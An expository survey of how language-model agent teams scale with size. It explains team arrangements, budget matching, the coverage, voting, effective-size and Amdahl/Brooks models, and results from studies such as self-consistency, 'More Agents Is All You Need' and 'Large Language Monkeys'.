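# How Task Performance Changes with the Number of Cooperating Language-Model Agents

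## What counts as adding agents, and how the effect is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, it takes a prompt and returns an answer. A language-model agent is a model working in a loop. It reads the state of a task, selects a step, acts through a tool such as a web search or a code editor, receives the result, and repeats. Two or more agents working on one task make a team, which many papers call a multi-agent system.

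By 2025, commercial products were running several agents on a single request. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Grok 4 Heavy, in which every copy of the model attempts the same problem, and Claude Research, in which different copies work on different parts of it. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,024 agents rebuild one piece of software together.

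Interest in such numbers comes partly from the prospect of automated research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has built an "Automated Alignment Researcher", which it runs as a team of parallel agents that propose ideas, run experiments and share findings and code. The company considers adding such researchers far easier and cheaper than adding human ones. A company that can run a thousand copies has a practical reason to ask how much the thousandth adds. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) contrasts research with factory production. Doubling everything that goes into a factory at least doubles its output, since a second factory can repeat what the first one does, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one result. Extra researchers help only as far as someone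 can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results, and Trammell argues that today's tools limit how much research effort can be useful at once.

### Agents, copies and the harness

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent by four parts: a language model that reasons, a set of tool actions, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the pair is added to the end of the history. One such pair might be a search for the word "pandas" and the reply that five files contain it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so a history that grows too long must lose some of its contents to fit.

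The model produces only text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out the actions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. It distinguishes the harness from the session, a log of everything that has happened, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" in much the same way. Anthropic's design keeps the log outside the harness, so the harness holds nothing that must survive a crash, and running many agents means starting many harnesses.

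The operator can therefore make a copy without new training, by starting another loop with the same model and an empty log. The copies start out identical but come to behave differently, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and because each copy reads different results. Trammell argues that new copies don't need years of education, but that they share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

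A team of agents needs a second layer of software above the ordinary single-agent harness. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, the harness keeps each worker's conversation and runs its tools. The second layer gives each worker an identity and provides a shared file store, message channels, a searchable record of findings and a way to recover from failures. All the workers run the same model and receive the same instructions apart from an ID, so the team is homogeneous.

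What counts as one agent is partly a matter of convention. Kim and colleagues count an agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft as one agent, because it works in a single loop. In *PACE*, a proposal for how to evaluate teams, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) uses the flow of information to distinguish one agent from several. A thread is a chain of model calls that reads only the task and its own earlier output. Many short threads with a vote at the end are "more samples", one long thread is "more thinking", and a system has "more agents" only when one thread can read another's output. Ten copies that vote without communicating are ten samples by that definition, but Kim and colleagues class independent copies as a multi-agent system, so a headline about "more agents" can refer to either kind of system.

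### Four arrangements

The topology of a team is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues compare four.

In a team of *independent agents with an aggregator*, agents work on the same task without seeing one another's work, and a final step combines their answers. For example, ten agents might each answer the same question about a company's debts. The final step might take the most common answer, or test the attempts and keep the best one. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, it only joins the outputs together, which matters when interpreting their independent teams' poor results.

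An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to *workers* and combines their results. To predict whether a merger will go through, it might have one worker read the regulatory filings, another the news and a third the accounts, and then write an answer from their reports. The subagents in Claude Code, a programming tool, mostly work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, each returns its result to the main agent. An orchestrator can also divide a task that has no real parts. In one planning game that Kim and colleagues examined, a single agent makes a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only work that mattered.

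In *all-to-all exchange*, every agent can communicate with every other. Three agents might each propose a cause for a program's failure, read the other two proposals and revise their own over several rounds. Agents can also share a noticeboard instead of messaging each other individually. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a forum where any agent can post and read notes at any time, with no manager or assigned roles.

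In *a hybrid of the last two*, an orchestrator assigns the work, but workers may also contact each other. For example, one worker might build a website's database while another builds its pages, and the two agree directly on the data format. Claude Code's "agent teams" come close to this, with a lead agent, a shared task list and direct messages between teammates.

The number of communication lines grows faster in some arrangements than in others. An orchestrator with nine workers has nine lines, whereas ten agents that all message one another have 45. With a hundred agents, the figures are 99 and 4,950. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) borrow a prediction from the study of computer networks that assigning work centrally keeps messages few and shared files consistent, but one slow worker can hold up the rest. Letting agents choose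 their own work avoids that wait but leads to more messages and more conflicts over the same file.

### What studies count

Most studies report accuracy, the share of tasks that a team gets right. Coverage is a looser measure, the share of problems that at least one of N attempts solves. If three agents in ten find the right answer and six agree on the same wrong one, the problem counts towards coverage, but majority voting selects the wrong answer. Coverage yields usable answers only with a verifier, meaning a test, proof checker or judge that can pick out the correct attempt.

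Where a verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the corresponding measure is the expected best of N attempts. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. On average, one run drawn at random scores 5.4 and the better of two scores 7.1, while the best of all five scores 9. The result improves because there are more attempts to choose from, even though the agents are no more capable.

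Speed can be measured as output per hour when there are many separate jobs. For a single job, the usual measure is speedup, T(1)/T(N), the time one agent takes divided by the time N agents take. If one agent needs an hour and four need twenty minutes, the speedup is 3. Both are wall-clock times, counted from start to finish however many agents run at once. Zhan and colleagues report both the final score and how early each team reaches a given score. The two can differ, because a large team may reach a score sooner that a small team would have reached anyway. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses this distinction to argue, sceptically, that extra agents have so far been more useful for finishing many problems quickly than for solving harder ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues complain that evaluations mostly measure accuracy and leave efficiency,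 cost and robustness largely unexamined.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to record six measures of the resources a system uses: tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used for thinking, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. A system that uses less of one resource can use more of another, so counting only tokens can miss a delay. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average, while the multi-agent runs took the longest. The two groups had different kinds of task, so these figures do not show that teams save tokens.

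### Equal time and equal budget

How impressive it is for ten agents to beat one depends on how long the one agent had to work. The table shows two invented jobs in which every step takes twenty minutes and the agents lose nothing to coordination.

| Job | Ten agents, one hour | One agent, one hour | One agent, ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long list of unrelated bugs | 30 fixed | 3 fixed | 30 fixed |
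| A chain in which each step needs the one before | 3 steps | 3 steps | 30 steps |

An equal-time comparison gives the team and the single agent the same hour. An equal-budget comparison lets them use the same total computation, so the single agent gets ten hours. On the bug list, the team does ten times as much as the single agent at equal time. At equal budget it does the same amount but finishes nine hours sooner. On the chain, the team ties at equal time and does much worse at equal budget. Real jobs mostly fall between the bug list and the chain, and real teams also have coordination overhead, which is the computation and time spent on messages, waiting, conflicts and duplicated work.

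Zhan and colleagues compared teams over equal time. Every team had six hours, so the largest could use 6,144 agent-hours and the single agent six. This test suits a customer with a deadline and plenty of money, but it cannot show whether the money was well spent. Wang and colleagues define a budget as agents multiplied by running time, so one agent working for twelve hours uses the same budget as two working for six. They also show that the total number of agents is an incomplete description, because a hundred agents can be a hundred solo workers, ten separate teams of ten or one team of a hundred, all on the same budget. Kim and colleagues match the total number of passes through the loop, which leaves each member of a team with fewer passes than the single agent gets.

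The outcome of an equal-budget test depends on what a lone agent can do with the extra computation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the choice as one between "scale up" (using the budget to make one agent stronger) and "scale out" (spreading it over many agents). If a lone agent stops making progress after an hour, it is an easy baseline for a team to beat, even with nine more hours. A harder baseline is a group of independent copies with the same total budget as the team, scored by their best attempt or majority answer. Only that comparison separates the value of cooperation from the value of more attempts.

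Matching the budgets takes some care, because agents in a team also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out the price for a debate in which K agents talk for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages. In tokens, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. With five agents, three rounds and r equal to one half, that makes 15 + 20 = 35 answers. A study that sets this debate against a vote among five independent answers has given the debaters seven times the tokens.

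Researchers often cannot match resource use exactly across systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems by the number of thinking tokens requested, because the observed counts proved unreliable. In one series with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the observed count was only 1,267 when 10,000 tokens were requested. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a standard that does not require exact equality. Researchers who credit a gain to communication should show it against a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resource. They can rule out a gain if a baseline did at least as well as the communicating system while using no more of that resource.

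### Three shapes of curve

Suppose a team scores 40 with one agent. If the score rises to 55 with ten agents and 65 with a hundred, returns are diminishing, because the first nine extra agents added 15 points and the next ninety added only 10. If the score rises to 60 and stays there, the team has reached a plateau, a range of sizes in which further agents add little or nothing. If the score rises to 60 and then falls to 50, performance has declined, and the extra agents are harmful regardless of what they cost to run.

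Performance charts often show team size on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 64 to 128 agents is the same as from one to two. A straight upward line on such a chart means that the average gain per added agent halves with each doubling of the team. A curve may also flatten because the best teams already score near the test's maximum.

Declines in performance as agents are added need the most careful interpretation. A cooperating team's result can get worse as the team grows, whereas the best of N independent attempts cannot, since another attempt can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Under a fixed total budget, the team's result may fall simply because each agent has less computation. The harness can also cause a decline. In the forum that Wang and colleagues used, the index for teams of 64 and 100 agents listed only the newest and unread posts, so those teams differed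 from the smaller ones in both size and how posts were listed.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The conclusions of a mathematical model of a team follow from its assumptions, for instance that the agents make their mistakes independently. Researchers have to measure whether real agents meet those assumptions.

Controlled experiments vary the number or arrangement of agents while keeping the model, tools and task the same. They can show whether that change affects performance, but only for the range of tasks and team sizes they cover. Trammell proposes a controlled experiment on research that would measure how much progress increasingly large groups of agents make in a fixed period on a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The design is meant to separate the diminishing returns to parallel effort from the tendency of progress to get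 harder as research advances.

Analyses of recorded runs use the logs of failed teams to trace where the failure began. They are useful for showing how teams fail, such as when one agent's mistake carries over into the work of others. Without a matching run by a single agent, they cannot show whether one agent working alone would have done better.

Case reports describe one large project, usually in the words of the organisation that ran it. For example, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, from October 2026, describes agents working in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. Such a report can prove that thousands of agents can achieve a result, but finding out how many were needed requires repeating the work with fewer.

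In simulated societies, many agents interact, often with no common task to score. Such studies can show which habits and structures form in a large population, but they provide only indirect evidence of how much work that population would get done.

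## What mathematical models predict as a team grows

Most of the mathematics that researchers apply to agent teams predates language models and comes from survey statistics, parallel computer design and eighteenth-century voting theory. The easiest case to work out is a team whose members never communicate and whose operator can recognise a right answer.

### Independent attempts with a verifier

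Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is the expected coverage, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 0.65 after ten attempts, 0.90 after 22 and 0.99 after 44. Each further attempt adds nine tenths as much as the one before it. With p = 0.01, reaching 0.90 takes 230 attempts, and if p is zero, more attempts do not help.

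The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with p averaged over a whole test gives badly wrong predictions. Suppose half the problems in a test have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.01. The average is 0.255, from which the formula predicts that ten attempts will cover 95% of the test. The true figure is 55%, because ten attempts solve nearly all of the first half but only a tenth of the second. A hundred attempts cover 82%. Coverage of a mixed test can therefore keep rising slowly long after the easier problems are solved.

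Without a verifier, the operator has to pick an attempt at random, and it is correct with probability p however many attempts there are. A fallible verifier gives results between this case and that of a perfect verifier. Suppose it passes every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. At p = 0.1, a thousand attempts yield about 100 correct passes and 45 wrong ones, so an attempt that passes is correct 69% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't change the 69%. At p = 0.01, the figure drops to 17%. Harder problems therefore need a stricter verifier for extra attempts to be useful.

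### Majority voting

A team can choose an answer by vote without a verifier. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result on voting, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes there are two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p.

For three agents with p = 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.683 with five agents, 0.753 with eleven and about 0.98 with 101. With p = 0.4, it instead falls as the team grows, from 0.352 with three agents to 0.317 with five, 0.247 with eleven and about 0.02 with 101.

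To see why, add two voters to a team with an odd number N. They can change the result only if the existing vote came down to a single ballot. Two right votes then rescue a narrowly wrong majority, and two wrong votes overturn a narrowly right one. Writing m for (N + 1)/2 and C for the number of ways to choose m voters out of N, the difference between those two chances is

C × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

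Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly the last, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. For N = 1 and p = 0.6, the expression gives 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, the increase from 0.600 to 0.648.

With more than two possible answers, p no longer has to exceed one half for a large vote to succeed. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) call a question easy if a vote among infinitely many calls to the model would get it right, and difficult otherwise. Under a plain vote, a question is easy when the right answer is the model's most likely answer. If each agent is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10% of the votes on average, so the right answer wins a large enough vote. On one fact-checking question in their study, the model gave the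 right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote fails.

Filtering answers before the vote can reverse such a result, even if the verifier that does the filtering is too weak to certify any single answer. Chen and colleagues show that only the answers that pass the filter affect the vote. If a filter kept 90% of the right answers to that question and 40% of the wrong ones, the shares would become about 31% and 22%, and a large vote would succeed.

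### Tests with easy and difficult questions

Most tests contain some questions that a single agent usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. In a simple example, every question has two possible answers, and the probability p that an agent answers correctly is 0.8 for half the questions and 0.4 for the other half. Averaging the jury-theorem results for the two halves gives the accuracy on the whole test.

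| Voters | Questions with p = 0.8 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.290 | 0.628 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.174 | 0.587 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Accuracy peaks at five voters and then falls towards 0.5, the share of questions on which the right answer is the more likely one. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and has little room left to improve once five agents vote. On the difficult questions the agents are closer to an even split, so accuracy falls more slowly and keeps falling after the gains on the easy questions have nearly stopped.

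Chen and colleagues turn this into a formula for the best number of voters. If a share a of the questions is easy with probability p₁, and the rest are difficult with probability p₂, accuracy peaks (up to rounding) at

N* = 2 × log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

The formula applies to mixtures where accuracy first rises and then falls. For the test in the table, it gives 2 × log 3 / log 1.5, or about 5.4. If 60% of the questions were easy instead of half, it would give about 7.4.

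Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If 40% of the questions have p = 0.65 and the rest have p = 0.1, accuracy starts at 0.320, drops to 0.304 with three voters, recovers to 0.322 with seven and climbs towards 0.4 as more are added. Accuracy on the difficult questions starts low and soon gets close to zero, where it can't fall much further, while accuracy on the easy ones improves slowly. Someone who tested only one and three agents would wrongly conclude that voting harms performance on this task.

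Both declines can occur without any interaction between the agents, so a falling curve is not in itself a sign of bad coordination. The losses just past the peak are also small. In the table, going from five voters to eleven lowers accuracy by about one percentage point and more than doubles the cost.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that agents' errors are independent, which is unlikely when the agents are copies of one model. Survey statisticians have long had a similar problem, because ten people from one household reveal less about a country than ten strangers do. Leslie Kish published a correction for this in 1965, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to agents.

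Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the shared errors multiply that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For agents with p = 0.6 and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance that a second agent is right rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the first is right and falls to 0.3 if the first is wrong. Ten such agents have an effective size of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred have an effective size of 1.98, and the limit for any team is 1/ρ = 2. With ρ = 0.1, ten agents have an effective size of 5.3, and the limit is ten.

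Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate the accuracy of a vote by putting the effective size into a bell-curve approximation of the jury theorem. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the predicted accuracy is only about 61% even for an unlimited team. The approximation is rough for so few effective voters, since it gives 58% for a single agent instead of 60%.

The approximation can also be more seriously wrong. On the mixed test in the table, the agents answer each question independently, but their scores are correlated across the test because they all do well on one half and badly on the other. That correlation is 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, so effective size cannot exceed six, and the approximation predicts 69% for a very large team when the exact answer is 50%. The error arises because effective size measures how redundant the agents are, not how many questions the majority gets wrong.

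#### When correlation changes with team size

Kish's formula treats ρ as a constant. Bertalanič and Fortuna let it fall as the team grows, according to

ρ = cN^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall level of correlation, and β sets how quickly it falls. Substituting this into Kish's formula gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

For large N, the outcome depends on how the growth of N compares with the fall in ρ. If β is zero, correlation never falls and the effective size stops at 1/c. If β lies between zero and one, the effective size grows roughly as N^β/c, without limit but ever more slowly. If β is one or more, correlation falls fast enough for the effective size to grow in proportion to the team. At β = 1 exactly, it approaches N/(1 + c). With c = 0.5, the three cases look like this:

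| Agents | Ceiling (β = 0) | Slow growth (β = 0.25) | Linear growth (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 11 | 667 |

In the middle column, doubling the effective size eventually takes sixteen times as many agents. With five agents, the values in the first two columns would be 1.7 and 2.1, so a small trial needs precise measurements to distinguish a ceiling from slow growth. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted c and β to experiments with teams of up to 30 agents, so rows for larger teams are extrapolations.

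They also give a reason to expect a ceiling when agents discuss their answers. In their model, ρ stands for how far the agents agree, and each round of discussion removes a fixed fraction d of whatever disagreement is left. Starting from ρ₀, the correlation after t rounds is about

1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − d)^t

If ρ₀ = 0.5 and d = 0.3, two rounds raise the correlation to 0.755 and lower the ceiling on effective size from 2 to 1.3. The ceiling does not depend on the number of agents, so β is zero. It disappears only if both the initial correlation and the pull towards agreement shrink towards zero as the team grows. However, effective size is a poor measure of whether the discussion was useful, because agents who have all moved from a wrong answer to the right one also have an effective size of about one.

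Mixing different models raises the ceiling by lowering the correlation between some of the pairs. For equal groups of n agents, with correlation ρ_W within a group and ρ_B between groups, the formula becomes

N_eff = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ_W + (N − n)ρ_B)

Thirty copies of one model with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.9 independent agents. Ten copies each of three different models, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups and 0.2 between them, count as 3.2. The ceiling rises to 3.3 but remains, because adding more copies of the same three models doesn't change either correlation. These figures measure only independence. Replacing a strong model with a weaker one also lowers p, which may make the vote less accurate overall.

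### Time to finish a fixed job

Amdahl's law concerns how fast a team works. Call the time one agent needs for a job 1, and let f be the share of the work that can run in parallel. The remaining 1 − f has to happen in order and takes as long for a team as for one agent. N agents finish the parallel part in f/N, so the speedup is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Mieczkowski and colleagues apply this to agent teams and use shares of 0.5 and 0.95 to illustrate it.

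| Agents | Speedup, f = 0.5 | Speedup, f = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 19.6 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 |

At f = 0.95, the team reaches half its maximum speedup with 19 agents. The first column of speedups matches the effective team sizes for ρ = 0.5 because replacing the sequential share 1 − f with ρ turns Amdahl's formula into Kish's. A plateau at two could therefore come from duplicated errors if the researcher measured redundancy, or from sequential work if the researcher measured time.

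Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, made the argument without writing the formula. He observed that moving and organising data accounted for 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. The remaining overhead alone would limit parallel computers to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. In an agent team, the equivalent overhead might be planning the work and combining the results.

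Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. If a job takes one agent an hour of planning and then an hour of independent searches, ten agents can finish it in 66 minutes instead of 120. If the ten agents instead search for the full second hour, the team completes eleven agent-hours of work in two hours, 5.5 times as much as one agent would in the same time. Gustafson's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest as a complement, describes this second case. It suits tasks that can grow with the team, such as a literature search that can always include more papers, but not tasks of fixed size, such as fixing a particular bug.

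Amdahl's law also assumes that the parallel part of a task can be divided evenly among any number of agents. If that part consists of ten indivisible one-hour pieces, any team of five to nine agents takes two hours to finish it, and an eleventh agent has nothing to do.

#### The cost of communication

Amdahl's formula has no term for communication, so its predicted speedup levels off but never falls. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book on managing software projects, explains how speedup can fall. If each part of a job must be coordinated separately with every other part, the coordination effort grows in proportion to the number of possible pairs, N(N − 1)/2. That number grows roughly with N², while each agent's share of the parallel work shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

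An invented example combines the two. Suppose f = 0.95 and each pair of agents adds a thousandth of the original job to the total time. The time becomes 0.05 + 0.95/N + 0.001 × N(N − 1)/2. The speedup peaks at 5.3 with ten agents and falls to 3.5 with twenty, and a team of 44 is slower than one agent. This formula is pessimistic because it assumes the whole team waits during every conversation. If all agents could talk in pairs at the same time, each would wait only for its own N − 1 conversations, and the best team would have 31 agents and a speedup of 9. The best team size therefore depends heavily on how the harness handles messages.

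Brooks's best-known remark, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", rests on the time lost to training and redividing the work as well as to communication. He introduced it as an outrageous oversimplification. His example is a job of twelve person-months, planned for three people over four months. The work planned for the first month takes two months, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it in. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress that month, and at least seven person-months remain at the end of it. Redividing the work into five parts also loses some of what was already done and lengthens the testing. Five people cannot finish in the one remaining month, and the project ends up as late as if nobody had joined.

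Introducing new agents to a project takes much less effort than training new people, since several copies can read the project's files at once without taking a colleague away from work. Redividing the job and testing the combined result still take time. As in Brooks's account of human teams, the number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of useful workers.

### Which model fits which task

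The coverage formula suits tasks whose results can be checked reliably, such as finding a formal proof or writing a program that must pass a thorough set of tests. The majority-voting formula suits questions with a short list of possible answers and no reliable way to check them. Its mixed-difficulty version is the safer default, because accuracy levels off below 100% if the language model favours a wrong answer on even a few questions. Kish's correction is useful for comparing teams that share a model or a conversation, but the effective size it gives is not a measure of accuracy. Amdahl's law suits jobs that can be divided in advance, such as translating two hundred files into another programming language, with a term added for communication overhead if changes to one file affect the others.

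Many projects need more than one of these models. A team rebuilding a large program might split most of the work among its agents, which Amdahl's law describes, and then assign ten agents to a single bug that none has been able to fix, which the coverage formula describes. None of the formulas accounts for an agent solving a problem because another agent's partial result gave it the missing idea. They treat p as fixed, so experiments are needed to measure how much teammates can raise it.

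The voting models describe the quality of one answer, and Amdahl's law describes the time needed to finish a fixed amount of work. A diagnosis may be more accurate when a hundred agents vote on it, but it arrives no sooner than one agent's would. Amdahl's law applies to jobs such as translating a set of files, which a hundred agents may finish much earlier than one. The law assumes that each translation is correct.

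## Experiments with independent answers and voting

The simplest way to add agents is to have each one answer the same question independently, then pool the answers. The agents don't divide the task or exchange messages, so experiments of this kind come closest to the conditions that the coverage and voting formulas assume. In most of these experiments, an "agent" is a single call to a model without tools, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would count as a sample.

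### From forty answers to ten thousand

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They drew 40 separate solutions to each question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with one answer to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution made almost no difference if they adjusted for the solution's length, but without that adjustment accuracy was only 59.9%. UL2-20B, the weakest model in the study, improved only from 4.1%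 to 7.3%, and it scored zero on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, whether it gave one answer or 40.

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mainly varied the number of answers and counted each model call as an agent. On GSM8K, the small model Llama2-13B scored 35% with one agent, about 54% with 15 and 59% with 40, so most of the gain came from the first 15 agents. The larger Llama2-70B scored 54% with a single answer. Gains on other tests were smaller, down to one point for Llama2-70B on a task about tracking chess positions. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so for programming tasks Li and colleagues chose the program whose text overlapped most with the others, which raised GPT-3.5's score from 67% to 73%. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-4 still scored higher (88%) than a vote among 40 GPT-3.5 agents (85%).

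In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and used the same attempts to measure coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) and the accuracy of voting. On MATH, a harder set of word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of picking one answer without a verifier: majority voting, a second model that scores the solutions, and a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the most any of these methods improved was from 40.5% to 41.4%, and accuracy had levelled off by about 100 attempts. Majority voting does not select a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts, even though that answer counts towards coverage.

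A hundred times as many attempts cut the uncovered share of MATH from 17% to 1.6%. If all the problems had been equally hard, 1,000 attempts would have left practically none, so the slow decline reflects the mixed difficulty of the test. Brown and colleagues fit many of their curves with the formula

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. Some combinations never got started. All eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

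In one of these experiments, each attempt was a full agent run with tools for searching and editing code. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug also solved more than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a lower total cost: 29.6% for about $11, compared with 26.7% for $51. These figures count a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer facing a new bug would have to write such tests first.

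Later work has mostly tried to get the same gain from fewer or better votes. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) repeated the method of Li and colleagues with at most 25 agents, because results in a preliminary study settled well before that number. In *EMS* (2026), agents answer one after another, and the harness stops calling them once one answer has a majority, which takes five matching answers with nine agents. *Aviary* (2024) applied voting to whole runs of tool-using agents instead of single calls, on multiple-choice questions about biological sequences and scientific papers. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both kinds of question, but some of that gain may have come from dropping failed and "unsure" runs before counting the votes.

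### Mixing models and instructions

If copies of one model repeat one another's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to make the agents differ. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested this with three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their seven question sets covered school maths, science, formal logic, medicine, common misconceptions and two kinds of common sense. Teams of two to 16 agents either were identical, had different personas (one agent might read that it is an expert mathematician, another that it is a careful logician), ran different models, or differed in both ways. The voting results, averaged over the question sets, were:

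| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The last row is the source of the paper's best-known claim, that two varied agents can match sixteen identical ones. The result is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because a vote between two agents cannot cancel errors. If a coin toss breaks the tie when they disagree, the pair is right exactly as often as its two members are on average. The two-agent result must therefore come from better individual answers or from how the harness breaks ties. The personas may have improved the individual answers. The choice of models may also have mattered, since two agents can run at most two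 of the three models, while the baseline averages the results of separate teams for each of the three, including the weakest.

The higher peaks in the last column are better evidence, but the baseline is still an average model rather than the best one. Yang and colleagues give results for each model on Formal Logic. When both teams used personas, the mixed team beat the best single-model team by three or four points with two, eight and 12 agents, and lost by one or two points with four and 16. Each question is worth 0.8 points, so these gaps amount to one to five questions. The headline claim does hold on this test, where the mixed pair scored 48.4% and the best team of 16 identical agents scored 44.4%.

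Yang and colleagues explain the plateau with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z everything the agents write. Then

I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who has read the question, and the left-hand side is how much of that uncertainty the agents' output removes. For four equally likely options, the limit is two bits, however many agents there are. The same limit applies to any source of information, including a single agent, so it cannot show where the plateau is. It is also a poor fit for some tasks. For example, the question in a maths problem determines the answer, so the uncertainty is strictly zero, although finding the answer may take a lot of work.

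A second result is more informative about team size but requires stronger assumptions. Suppose a team's output contains K independent lines of evidence, and each has probability α of supplying any given missing piece. Then at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains. With α = 0.3, that is at most 49% for two lines, 24% for four and 6% for eight. On this account, copies stop helping because they increase the number of agents but not K.

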